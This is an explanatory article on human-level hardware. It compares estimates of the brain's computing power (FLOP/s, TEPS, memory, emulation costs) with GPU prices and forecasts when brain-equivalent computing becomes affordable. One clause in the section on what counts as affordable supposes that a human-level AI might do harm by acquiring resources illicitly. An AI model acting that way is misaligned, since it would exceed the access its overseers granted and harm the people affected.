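# What affordable human-level hardware would mean for AI and society

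## What is human-level hardware, and why would its arrival matter?

Human-level hardware is computing equipment that does as many computations per second as a human brain. The term is part of a long-running attempt to forecast artificial intelligence from the price of computers. If the brain is in some useful sense a computer, one can ask how powerful a computer would match it, and when that computer will cost less than a person's time. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the question its best-known form in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, returned to it in Katja Grace's *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (2015), and guessed that on one measure of computing, matching a brain would cost under $100 an hour within seven to fourteen years (2022 to 2029).

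Forecasters are interested in when human-level hardware will become affordable because cheap hardware might lead to human-level AI, meaning AI that can do the mental tasks people do at least as well as they do. How closely the AI would follow the hardware is disputed.

### Measuring a computer against a brain

The most common measure of computing speed is FLOP/s, or floating point operations per second. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers that the computer stores in a form similar to scientific notation. Without the "/s", FLOP refers to an amount of work rather than a speed. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists LineShine in Shenzhen as the fastest supercomputer in its June ranking, at about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Moravec counted in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, which is roughly comparable to millions of FLOP/s.

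A big computer also has to move numbers between its processors and its memory, and on many jobs this takes longer than the arithmetic. Traversed edges per second (TEPS) measures how fast a computer can do this. The test times how quickly the computer can search an enormous random network of points by following the links between them. A brain can't run this test, but its neurons and synapses form a network, so AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates its performance by multiplying the number of synapses by the rate at which neurons fire. The result is 18 trillion to 640 trillion TEPS. The best supercomputer of the time reached 23 trillion. NVIDIA, the chip maker, has since reported 410 trillion from a cluster of 8,192 of its H100 chips.

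Making a forecast from either measure requires price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that this is the right thing to track because it reflects every kind of improvement in computer design, while Moore's law covers only the shrinking of transistors.

Measuring in FLOP/s makes the idea of a computer equal to a brain look clearer than it is. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, compared asking how many FLOP/s equal a brain to asking how many bricks equal a steel bridge. Carlsmith asked instead how many FLOP/s would be enough to do every mental task the brain does. That question has an answer, at least in principle, though a smaller number might also be enough.

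### Running a mind, training one, and the software

A machine as fast as a brain still needs software. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* defines human-level software as software that uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does to produce any behaviour a human can produce. Human-level hardware running human-level software would be human-level AI. More efficient software could achieve the same result on a slower machine, while less efficient software would need a faster one, so human-level AI could come before human-level hardware or long after it.

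Programmers train most of today's AI software rather than writing it line by line. During training, a computer runs a model on a huge number of examples or practice attempts and adjusts the model's internal numbers as it goes. In an example from Carlsmith, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero trained on about 5 million games. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less computation than training did.

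Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* cites the report's estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match a brain at its tasks. A machine running at that speed would take about 3,200 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Someone could therefore own enough hardware to run thousands of human-level minds but not enough to train one.

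Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, pointed out in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) that training the first very intelligent machine is expensive, but training the next costs very little because the contents of the first one's memory can be copied. Moravec expected large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, to do the learning for every robot sold. Training costs affect whether human-level AI gets made at all. Human-level hardware is about the cost of inference, which determines whether that AI can undercut a human worker.

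### What counts as affordable

Supercomputers in 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars, and Moravec thought nobody would use one to imitate a single person when there were millions of real people to hire. He thought a machine that did a person's work would be worth building only once it was cheaper than the person, which he estimated would happen when the machine's "brain" cost roughly $1,000. He expected such machines in the 2020s.

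Moravec's price threshold for human-level hardware fell over time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that his first write-up, in 1974, imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars. By the mid-1980s, with no such project in sight, he was waiting for a $10,000 computer, and in the 1990s for a $1,000 one.

Grace (2015), in a post a month before her TEPS forecast, found the $1,000 bar hard to understand. A machine at that price that lasts three years and works only 40 hours a week costs 16 cents an hour. If it does a person's job, it can earn several hundred times that, so somebody would surely have bought one when it was much more expensive. Her own bar was $1 million, roughly what a machine is worth if it lasts three years and replaces a person who earns about $50 an hour. AI Impacts also uses $100 an hour as a very rough figure for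 what people earn, which comes to $2.6 million over three years of round-the-clock work.

The conversion between the two kinds of price is simple division:

hourly price = purchase price ÷ (years of life × hours of use per year)

Three years contain 26,280 hours, or 6,240 at 40 hours a week. Leaving out electricity, this gives:

| Purchase price | Per hour, running day and night | Per hour, running 40 hours a week |
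|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (Moravec) | $0.04 | $0.16 |
| $1 million (Grace) | $38 | $160 |
| $2.6 million (AI Impacts) | $99 | $417 |

The million-dollar machine costs less than a $50-an-hour worker only if it also runs for most of the night. That seems a fair assumption for a computer, if there is enough work to fill the time. A wage of $100 an hour is generous, and Grace describes the people a machine would replace at that price as well paid.

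Unless another price is given, "affordable human-level hardware" means hardware that costs less than $100 an hour. The choice of threshold greatly affects the forecast. A threshold of $1 million is a thousand times higher than one of $1,000, a difference equal to twelve years of progress if price-performance improves tenfold every four years, or thirty years if it improves tenfold every ten.

The term "human-level AI" causes a related confusion. In *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015), Grace complains that people use it both for a machine that matches a person at any cost and for one that does so for the price of a person's labor, and then imagine the two arriving together. The expensive machine could come years earlier. It would matter for how people react to AI, and for whether an AI might do harm by acquiring resources illicitly, as AI Impacts (2014) notes. Replacing workers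 and speeding up the economy depend on the cheaper machine.

### The hardware argument

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg wrote out the reasoning that links cheap hardware to social upheaval in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), in order to examine it. With the last step added from Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), an account of their conference talk, it goes roughly like this:

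1. Computers keep getting cheaper, and within a few decades processing power greater than a human brain's is inexpensive.
2. Once it is inexpensive, people develop the software for human-level AI within another two or three decades.
3. Human-level AI leads to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster.

By their dates, human-level AI arrives before 2060 and the intelligence explosion by 2070. A milder version of step 3 doesn't require an explosion. If a machine can do a person's job for less than the person's wage, employers will buy many machines, which would itself be a large social change.

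Sandberg called step 1 "pretty plausible" and step 3 "moderately plausible". Critics usually dispute step 2, because people can have a fast computer without knowing how to make it think.

Moravec was the firmest believer in step 2. In 1976, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he complained that AI researchers were using machines up to a million times too slow, and compared them to people trying to design an aeroplane without a decent engine: "With enough power anything will fly." By 1998 he could cite some history in support. The computers available to AI programs had stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. After that their power doubled yearly, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. In comments published with Moravec's paper, the economist Robin Hanson objected that Moravec had picked his examples from fields that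 many researchers had avoided because they thought computing power was the obstacle there.

The other writers usually listed as proponents held step 2 more loosely, since they didn't think fast hardware alone would be enough. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy a brain's worth of computing around 2023, but called the hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and looked to brain scanning for the software. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge treated brain-level hardware as a precondition and expected the software to take many false starts. Solomonoff fits the list less well. He guessed that hardware equal to a brain cost about $10 million in 1985 and would halve in price about every four years, but he thought the critical bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which might be one to fifty years away.

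Solomonoff did work out step 3 in unusual detail. Suppose that ten thousand human-level machines amount to a second community of computer scientists. At his 1985 prices they would cost $100 billion, and forty years of halving would bring that down to about $100 million. Now let *c* be the size of the whole community, people and machines together, starting at 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and *R* the yearly spending on machines as a fraction of that $100 million. Then

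d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*  and  d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

with *A* = (ln 2)/4, which makes a community of size 1 halve the price of computing every four years. More machines make prices fall faster, and lower prices buy more machines. For any positive *R* the community reaches infinite size in a finite time, about eleven years if spending is $10 million a year. Solomonoff knew that an infinity of this kind usually means the equations have stopped being valid, and settled for a hundredfold growth over the eleven years. He compared the effect on society to receiving relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and computers all in a single year.

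The argument depends mostly on the second equation, in which twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Sandberg doubted that 10,000 AI researchers could do in one year what 1,000 do in ten, because experiments take time and each one depends on the results of the last.

### The 2015 forecast

The AI Impacts forecast puts a date on step 1. Supercomputer time in 2015 cost about $0.26 an hour per billion TEPS, so the brain's 18 trillion to 640 trillion TEPS came to between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour. To buy such a machine outright would have cost $200 million to $7 billion, by the reckoning of AI Impacts, which assumed five years of use. Against a target of $100 an hour that was 47 to 1,700 times too expensive. The group assumed that prices fall tenfold every four years, and the wait is then

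4 × log₁₀(47) ≈ 7 years  to  4 × log₁₀(1,700) ≈ 13 years.

(The published headline was seven to fourteen, hence 2029 and not 2028.)

AI Impacts called the result "highly uncertain", and Grace called the rate of price decline a "fairly wild guess". The dates depend heavily on that rate. In the group's later hardware timeline, the price of computing had recently been falling tenfold only every ten to sixteen years. If TEPS prices fell tenfold per decade, the same gaps would take 17 and 32 years to close, and the window would run from 2032 to 2047. Counting in FLOP/s instead gives an earlier date. By 2020, ten chips at about $10,000 each could supply Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, at a cost of a few dollars an hour over three years.

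Even a rough date for human-level hardware can be useful. Grace considered two extremes. The brain might run on simple ideas, in which case a little tinkering would produce human-level AI as soon as a project could afford enough hardware. Or it might depend on algorithmic secrets that no feasible amount of hardware could replace. Most possibilities lie between these, and in those cases human-level AI is unusually likely to arrive around the time human-level hardware does. The estimates Grace had for that time ranged from before 2015 to 2055. She wrote that people might act differently if they knew the chance of human-level AI would rise substantially in the next ten years than if they knew the hardware was forty years away. In the second case, a government could leave the problem to its successors.

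The date human-level hardware arrives is also useful after it has passed. If the hardware arrives and little changes, then hardware was far from the only obstacle to human-level AI. Grace thought that anyone sure that this had occurred might reasonably expect human-level AI later than they otherwise would.

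## How much computing does a human brain do?

Whether human-level hardware already exists depends on how much computing a brain does, and published estimates range from about 10¹² FLOP/s to more than 10²⁵. Much of the spread comes from ignorance about how the brain processes information. The rest arises because some estimates are for the computing needed to do the tasks a person does, while others are for the far larger amount needed to copy the brain's inner workings.

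Nearly every estimate starts from the same anatomy. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along a fibre called the axon. At a synapse, the junction with another neuron, a spike usually releases chemicals that make the other neuron more or less likely to fire. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*). In recordings from human patients, neurons often average 0.5 to 4 spikes a second, though some reach 10 to 20 or more during a task.

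### Scaling up from the eye

Moravec found a way to avoid deciding what a neuron is worth. He looked for a piece of nervous tissue whose job a computer could already do, and chose the retina, the thin layer at the back of the eye that handles the first stage of vision. He took its job to be detecting edges and movement. Robot vision programs of the 1990s needed about 100 instructions for one such detection. The retina makes about a million of them at a time, and refreshes them about ten times a second:

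10⁶ detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up the retina's computing gives an estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS, for the whole brain.

Moravec's figure for the retina and the scaling from retina to brain are both shaky. Carlsmith notes that a retina also anticipates motion, adapts to changing light and signals when something expected fails to appear. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict the firing of the retina's output cells, and for a whole retina these would need roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. The multiplier from retina to brain could be anywhere from a thousand to a million, depending on whether it is based on mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Across that range, Moravec's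 figure implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, and the neural networks imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith treats the higher range as weak evidence because the networks may be far more elaborate than the job requires, and because the retina is more specialised and less able to learn than most of the brain.

The same method can be roughly applied to the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP to label a picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The visual cortex holds roughly 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so scaling up by neuron count gives 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. The real figure should be higher by an unknown amount, because the visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning besides labelling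 pictures, and the classifiers of the time failed on pictures that people found easy.

### Counting spikes

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to a count of the signals that pass between neurons. The idea is that whatever happens inside a cell can affect a person's behaviour only by changing the signals that the cell sends out. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore ignore the rest. The count goes:

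synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) × (0.1 to 1) × (1 to 100) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Adding a synapse's contribution to the receiving neuron's running total takes about one FLOP, and allowing up to 100 leaves room for complications. A model must also compute whether each neuron fires, for which Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. With 10¹¹ neurons, this again gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The top of the range would be enough to run a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron, which tracks the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to think that unnecessary.

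He expects learning to fit in the same range, partly because many of the changes it involves are slow. Other kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that spread between cells, may matter a lot for behaviour, but they are mostly slower, rarer or less precise than spikes, so they should add little to the total. His best guess, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, is in the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale.

The estimate depends heavily on the firing rate. Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second at each connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Using one calculation a second at each connection, which is close to the average firing rate, gives 10¹⁴.

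Carlsmith thinks there is less than a 10% chance that matching the brain requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He also warns that the experts he consulted weren't a representative sample, and that the way he found them may have favoured people sympathetic to low numbers. People still use his estimate, but with little new evidence for it. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses his 10¹⁵ unchanged. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on measuring civilisations by their computing, uses 10¹⁶ within a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and calls the unit "a deliberately rough yardstick". Neither paper adds a new measurement of the brain.

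### Traffic between neurons

The TEPS estimate from AI Impacts leaves out the arithmetic and counts each spike that crosses a synapse as one traversed edge:

(1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses) × (0.1 to 2 spikes per second) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

The range runs from the product of the two low inputs to the product of the two high ones. Most of the 36-fold spread comes from the firing rate.

Using this to measure the brain's performance requires several assumptions. The calculation ignores communication inside neurons. It uses neurons' average firing rate in place of the average rate at synapses, which would be wrong if the most active neurons have unusually many or few connections. It also assumes that following a link in the benchmark does as much as delivering a spike. A spike could carry more information through its exact timing, though one of the estimate's authors expected this to change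 the result by less than a factor of two.

The largest benchmark graphs also differed from the brain in shape. They had about 2 × 10¹² points with 32 links each, while the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with 3,600 to 6,400 links each. AI Impacts expects this to matter little, because the time a search takes depends mainly on the number of links. The benchmark's links are also random, which is probably the hardest case for a computer. If the brain's connections are mostly local, imitating them should be easier than the TEPS figure implies.

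There are decent reasons to think that communication limits a brain-sized machine more than arithmetic does. When engineers make a computer bigger, the number of connections it needs grows faster than the number of processors. The brain also seems to devote a lot of its resources to communication. AI Impacts estimates that it uses at least a tenth of its energy to send signals along axons, which also make up much of its mass. Evolution would presumably have reduced this use of resources if it brought little benefit. However, a machine with a different design might not have the same bottleneck.

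The number of chips needed to match a brain depends heavily on the measure used. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so by Carlsmith's best guess one chip is enough. The 8,192 H100s reached 410 trillion TEPS, which is about 20 chips per trillion. At that rate, the brain's 18 trillion to 640 trillion TEPS would take between 360 and 12,800 chips.

The benchmark probably overstates the difficulty for AI, because AI programs usually read numbers in the order they are stored. An H100 can read about 3 trillion bytes a second from its memory. If each synapse's strength took up two bytes and the strengths were stored in the order they were needed, it would still take 12 to 430 H100s to read them as often as the brain uses them.

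### The case for 10²¹

All these counts treat the neuron as a fairly simple device that adds up its inputs, but many researchers think it does more. Most signals reach a neuron on its dendrites, branches that can produce their own spikes, so a single branch can combine its inputs before the cell body receives anything. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained a deep neural network to imitate one detailed model of a neuron. Carlsmith notes that their result could suggest a need for about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain, or 10¹⁰ per neuron. The top of his own range is 10⁶ per neuron.

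A machine-learning researcher had reached the same figure in 2015 by comparing each neuron to a small convolutional network, the kind of program that was then best at recognising images. Such a network multiplies its input by grids of numbers called filters. The filter for the granule cells of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, was 3 branches by 4 dendrites by 5 time steps. The filter for the much larger Purkinje cells was 10 by 1,000 by 5. The brain has about 50 billion granule cells and 100 million Purkinje cells, and the cerebellum accounts for nearly all the computing in this estimate. The total was 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The researcher considered this a lower bound because it left out learning, chemical reactions inside neurons, changes in gene activity, and glia, the cells that surround and support neurons.

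The brain does all of these things, but researchers disagree about how much computing it takes to imitate them. Dendrites may not take much. Zanichelli and colleagues report that dividing a neuron into two to five compartments is often thought enough to capture how its dendrites and body interact. The 2015 estimate also used firing rates of 50 to 1,000 times a second for each neuron, far above the averages in human recordings.

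Learning and brain chemistry are complicated, but much of both is slow. A computer can update a process that takes minutes or hours once a second or less often. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, includes an estimate for a common model of learning in which synapses change according to the timing of spikes. If a synapse needs 100 FLOP for each spike and spikes arrive about once a second, the whole brain needs roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for this learning. That isn't negligible compared with Carlsmith's best guess, but it is far below 10²¹.

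Physics supplies another reply. The brain runs on about 20 watts. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. So 20 watts can pay for at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second

If the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP's worth of processing, it can't do more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. To do 10²¹ FLOP/s, it would have to run within a factor of seven of the theoretical limit, which would be remarkable for an organ that also has to grow and repair itself. Carlsmith finds arguments of this kind persuasive but not conclusive. For instance, a digital computer might need many FLOP to imitate a single physical event in the brain.

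The high estimates also share a weakness with the neural network models of the retina. They show that a particular model of a neuron takes a lot of computation to run, but leave open whether a model that takes less would be enough. Carlsmith's probability of "less than 10%" seems about right for 10²¹. The evidence against 10¹⁶ or 10¹⁷ is much weaker.

### Copying a brain costs more than matching it

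*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) describes whole brain emulation as one-to-one modelling of the function of an entire brain. Zanichelli and colleagues explain how this differs from imitating what a brain produces. A language model trained on somebody's diary may write in the person's style, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

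*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the standard estimates: 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² for a model that follows the electrical activity within each neuron, and 10²⁵ for one that also tracks the chemicals involved in the cell's metabolism. The roadmap's full range, from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰, reflects uncertainty about how much detail an emulation needs. The 2025 report still calls the requirements "radically uncertain".

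What the newer work adds is a worked calculation for models that people actually use. In the report's more detailed scenario, each neuron has five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments, and each synapse weakens or strengthens briefly with use. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web summary of the report, put a human-scale simulation at about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s with 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes). The LessWrong essay breaks the figure down using the report's data:

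| Part of the model | Number | FLOP/s each | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 3.45 × 10⁶ | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Synapses | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 8.0 × 10⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |

Synapses account for 98% of the computation. Each needs only 8 FLOP per update, but the program updates all of them 10,000 times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. Carlsmith counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, which happens once a second or less. This difference explains most of the gap between his estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and the emulators' 10¹⁹.

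An emulation could also count computation per spike, as Carlsmith does. In an event-driven simulation, the computer updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one step what has changed since the last one. At about 100 FLOP per spike and one spike a second, the synapses' share falls from 1.4 × 10¹⁹ to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is inside Carlsmith's range. The neurons still need continuous updating, so they take up the largest share of the computation. With allowances for long-term learning and for coordinating thousands of chips, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates a total of 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. An AI model wrote most of the essay's appendices, which contain these calculations. The multiplication is correct, but the allowance for coordination is mostly guesswork, and no one has yet demonstrated such savings on a network of this size.

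Simulations have been slower than arithmetic alone would suggest. In 2021 a Japanese team ran a model of the cerebellum, with 68 billion simple neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses, on the K computer, which could do 1.13 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The simulation ran 578 times slower than real time. Running it in real time at the same efficiency would take about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even though the model had only about a thirtieth of a brain's synapses.

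A group at Fudan University in Shanghai later simulated all 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics chips, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. To fit the model on the machine, it cut the synapses to an average of about 600 per neuron. Schons says in *Building Brains on a Computer* that this is five to ten times too few. The group had no wiring diagram to copy, so it inferred the connections from brain scans.

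Even 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would not be enough to emulate a complete person. The 2025 scenarios leave out long-term changes to synapses, so the emulated brain could not form new memories. They also omit glia and the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole regions. Adding hundreds of compartments to each neuron would require even more computing.

An engineer who only wants to reproduce the brain's abilities can leave out anything that doesn't help with the task. Schons compares this with an aeroplane, which flies without feathers or flapping wings. A designer can ignore the brain's need to grow from a limited set of genes, fit inside a skull and work with slow, noisy parts. The computing needed for an emulation is therefore an upper limit on the computing needed to match a person's abilities. If a faithful emulation runs at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, that is enough to match a person, but the minimum could be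 thousands of times lower.

### Memory and energy

A machine that is fast enough may still have too little memory to store what a brain stores. In 2015 the neuroscientist Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated that the strength of a synapse can store about 4.7 bits. For 170 trillion synapses, that comes to 10¹⁴ bytes, or 100 terabytes. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses a rougher figure of 10¹⁵ bytes. An emulation needs more memory because it must also record where each synapse leads and what state it is in. At 16 bytes per synapse, the total is 2.7 petabytes.

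An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing 10¹⁴ bytes would take 1,250 of them, 10¹⁵ bytes would take 12,500, and the emulation would take 34,000. Carlsmith recounts that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store a simulated brain's synapses, so he had the computer regenerate the brain's anatomy at every step. Memory has also been falling further behind processing. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has improved about threefold every two years, while memory speed has improved only 1.6-fold.

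The memory figures probably overstate what a useful AI needs. A program as capable as a person at work wouldn't need to store a lifetime of personal memories, and many running copies of a program can share one set of parameters. But anyone who prices a machine by FLOP/s alone assumes that its software fits in the memory that comes with the chips.

Energy comparisons usually favour the brain, but the margin depends on the estimate of how much computing the brain does. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, while a brain uses about 20. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one chip matches it using 35 times the power. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, matching it takes 3,500 times the power. At 10¹³, one chip could match a hundred brains at 7 watts each, making it more efficient than the brain. A machine with 10¹⁴ bytes of fast memory would draw about 875 kilowatts, some 44,000 times as much as a brain. Energy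 efficiency matters less for affordability than these ratios suggest, because running a chip at 700 watts uses only cents' worth of electricity an hour.

The most reasonable starting point for pricing a machine that does a person's work is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, within a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The TEPS and memory figures suggest that the true cost might be hundreds or thousands of times higher if AI turns out to need the brain's connections as well as its arithmetic. The chip counts below assume that an H100 runs at its full 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Brain simulations can't use the circuits that make the H100 so fast on AI programs, so the clock-driven emulation would actually need about 200,000 chips for its arithmetic, and more to move the data.

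| Estimate | Amount | What it measures | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, retina | 10¹⁴ instructions/s | Matching behaviour, scaled up from edge and motion detection | About 0.1 |
| Carlsmith, spike count | 10¹³–10¹⁷ FLOP/s, best guess 10¹⁵ | Enough to do the brain's tasks, with the right software | 0.01–100, best guess 1 |
| Carlsmith, networks of the retina | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ FLOP/s | Matching the brain, scaled up from predicted retina signals | 10–100,000 |
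| AI Impacts | 1.8 × 10¹³–6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS | Signals passing between neurons | 360–12,800 |
| Neurons as deep networks | About 10²¹ FLOP/s | Imitating every neuron, including its dendrites | 1 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 10¹⁸, 10²² or 10²⁵ FLOP/s | Emulation at three levels of detail | 1,000, 10 million or 10 billion |
| Zanichelli and colleagues | About 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | Real-time emulation without long-term learning | 10,000 |
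| The same, event-driven | 3 × 10¹⁷–10¹⁸ FLOP/s | Emulation that updates synapses only when spikes arrive, with learning | 300–1,000 for speed, 10,000–40,000 for memory |
| Synapse strengths | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ bytes | Storage | 1,250–12,500 |

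## What does human-level hardware cost now, and what will it cost in ten years?

In mid-October 2026 an Nvidia H100 rented for about $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is right, one H100 matches a brain, and human-level hardware costs a small fraction of $100 an hour. If the brain needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, the hardware costs $274 an hour and should become affordable around 2029. People know chip prices far better than they know how much computing power the brain needs, but rents still rose for most of 2026, when much of the industry had expected them to fall.

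### The 2017 formula

In 2017 AI Impacts used a simple formula to date the arrival of human-level hardware:

T = log(H/C) ÷ log(R)

H is the computing speed per dollar at which a machine costs the same as a person, C is the speed per dollar today, and R is the factor by which speed per dollar grows each year. T is the number of years it takes to grow from C to H, when the hardware becomes affordable. A negative T means the hardware is already affordable.

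For H, the group assumed that a brain does 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which it got by converting its TEPS estimate. It divided this by its $2.6 million threshold to get 0.4 to 13 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. Cheap hardware at the time supplied 0.3 to 30 × 10⁹. R ran from 1.16, which is roughly tenfold growth every sixteen years, to 1.78, which is tenfold every four. The earliest and latest answers were:

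log[(0.4 × 10¹⁰) ÷ (30 × 10⁹)] ÷ log(1.16) ≈ −14 years

log[(13 × 10¹⁰) ÷ (0.3 × 10⁹)] ÷ log(1.16) ≈ 41 years

Human-level hardware might have arrived in 2003, or might not arrive until 2058. Both dates assume the slow growth rate, which makes the early date earlier and the late date later. At the faster rate, R = 1.78, the range shrinks from 55 years to 14.

AI Impacts also ran the calculation with full probability distributions instead of the end points. The resulting range ran from 14 years in the past to 22 years in the future, or from 31 years in the past to 99 years in the future with a much wider set of brain estimates. The group gave the narrower set 60% of the weight and concluded that there was a 30% chance that human-level hardware had already arrived, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would come later, but said it was not confident in these numbers.

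### The formula with 2026 data

The research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI chips, puts the price of an H100 at $26,000 in 2025. That is 3.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. Nvidia's newer GB300 delivers 2.33 times as much per dollar, or about 9.0 × 10¹⁰. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, so R is 1.49. If H stays as AI Impacts had it, the answers become:

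log(0.4 ÷ 9.0) ÷ log(1.49) ≈ −8 years

log(13 ÷ 3.8) ÷ log(1.49) ≈ 3 years

Some of this narrowing is real, because the 2017 estimates of how much computing a dollar bought differed a hundredfold, while these two chips differ by little more than a factor of two. But some of it appears only because we used a single growth rate, which leaves out the uncertainty about growth.

Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is a tenth of the lowest brain estimate that AI Impacts used here. It makes H only 3.8 × 10⁸ and T about −12 years with the H100. This fits surprisingly well with AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015), which gives a price of $7 × 10⁻¹⁴ an hour for each FLOP/s, or $70 an hour for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. By Carlsmith's estimate, then, affordable human-level hardware already existed when AI Impacts made its TEPS forecast. This was hard to notice in 2015 because the brain estimates AI Impacts was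 working with ran from 10¹³·⁵ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, which put the price anywhere from $2 an hour to $700 billion an hour.

The 30% estimate of the chance that the hardware has already arrived now looks much too low. For $100 an hour, a customer can rent 36 times the computing speed that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough, so anyone who accepts Carlsmith's odds should put the chance above 50%.

### An hourly price list

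The table below multiplies the number of H100s by $2.74. The last two columns assume that rents fall as fast as performance per dollar has been rising. Performance per dollar has been rising 49% a year, so rents would fall by a factor of 1.49¹⁰ ≈ 54 over ten years. Epoch AI adjusts for inflation, so the 2036 prices are in today's money.

| Computing speed | H100s | Per hour, October 2026 | Per hour, October 2036 | Falls below $100 |
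|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s (bottom of Carlsmith's range) | 0.01 | $0.03 | Under $0.01 | Already |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (Carlsmith's best guess) | 1 | $2.74 | $0.05 | Already |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (top of Carlsmith's range) | 100 | $274 | $5 | 2029 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (event-driven emulation, high estimate) | 1,000 | $2,740 | $51 | 2035 |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s (neurons as deep networks) | 1 million | $2.74 million | $51,000 | 2052 |

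Put the other way round, $100 an hour buys about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s today and would buy about 2 × 10¹⁸ in 2036.

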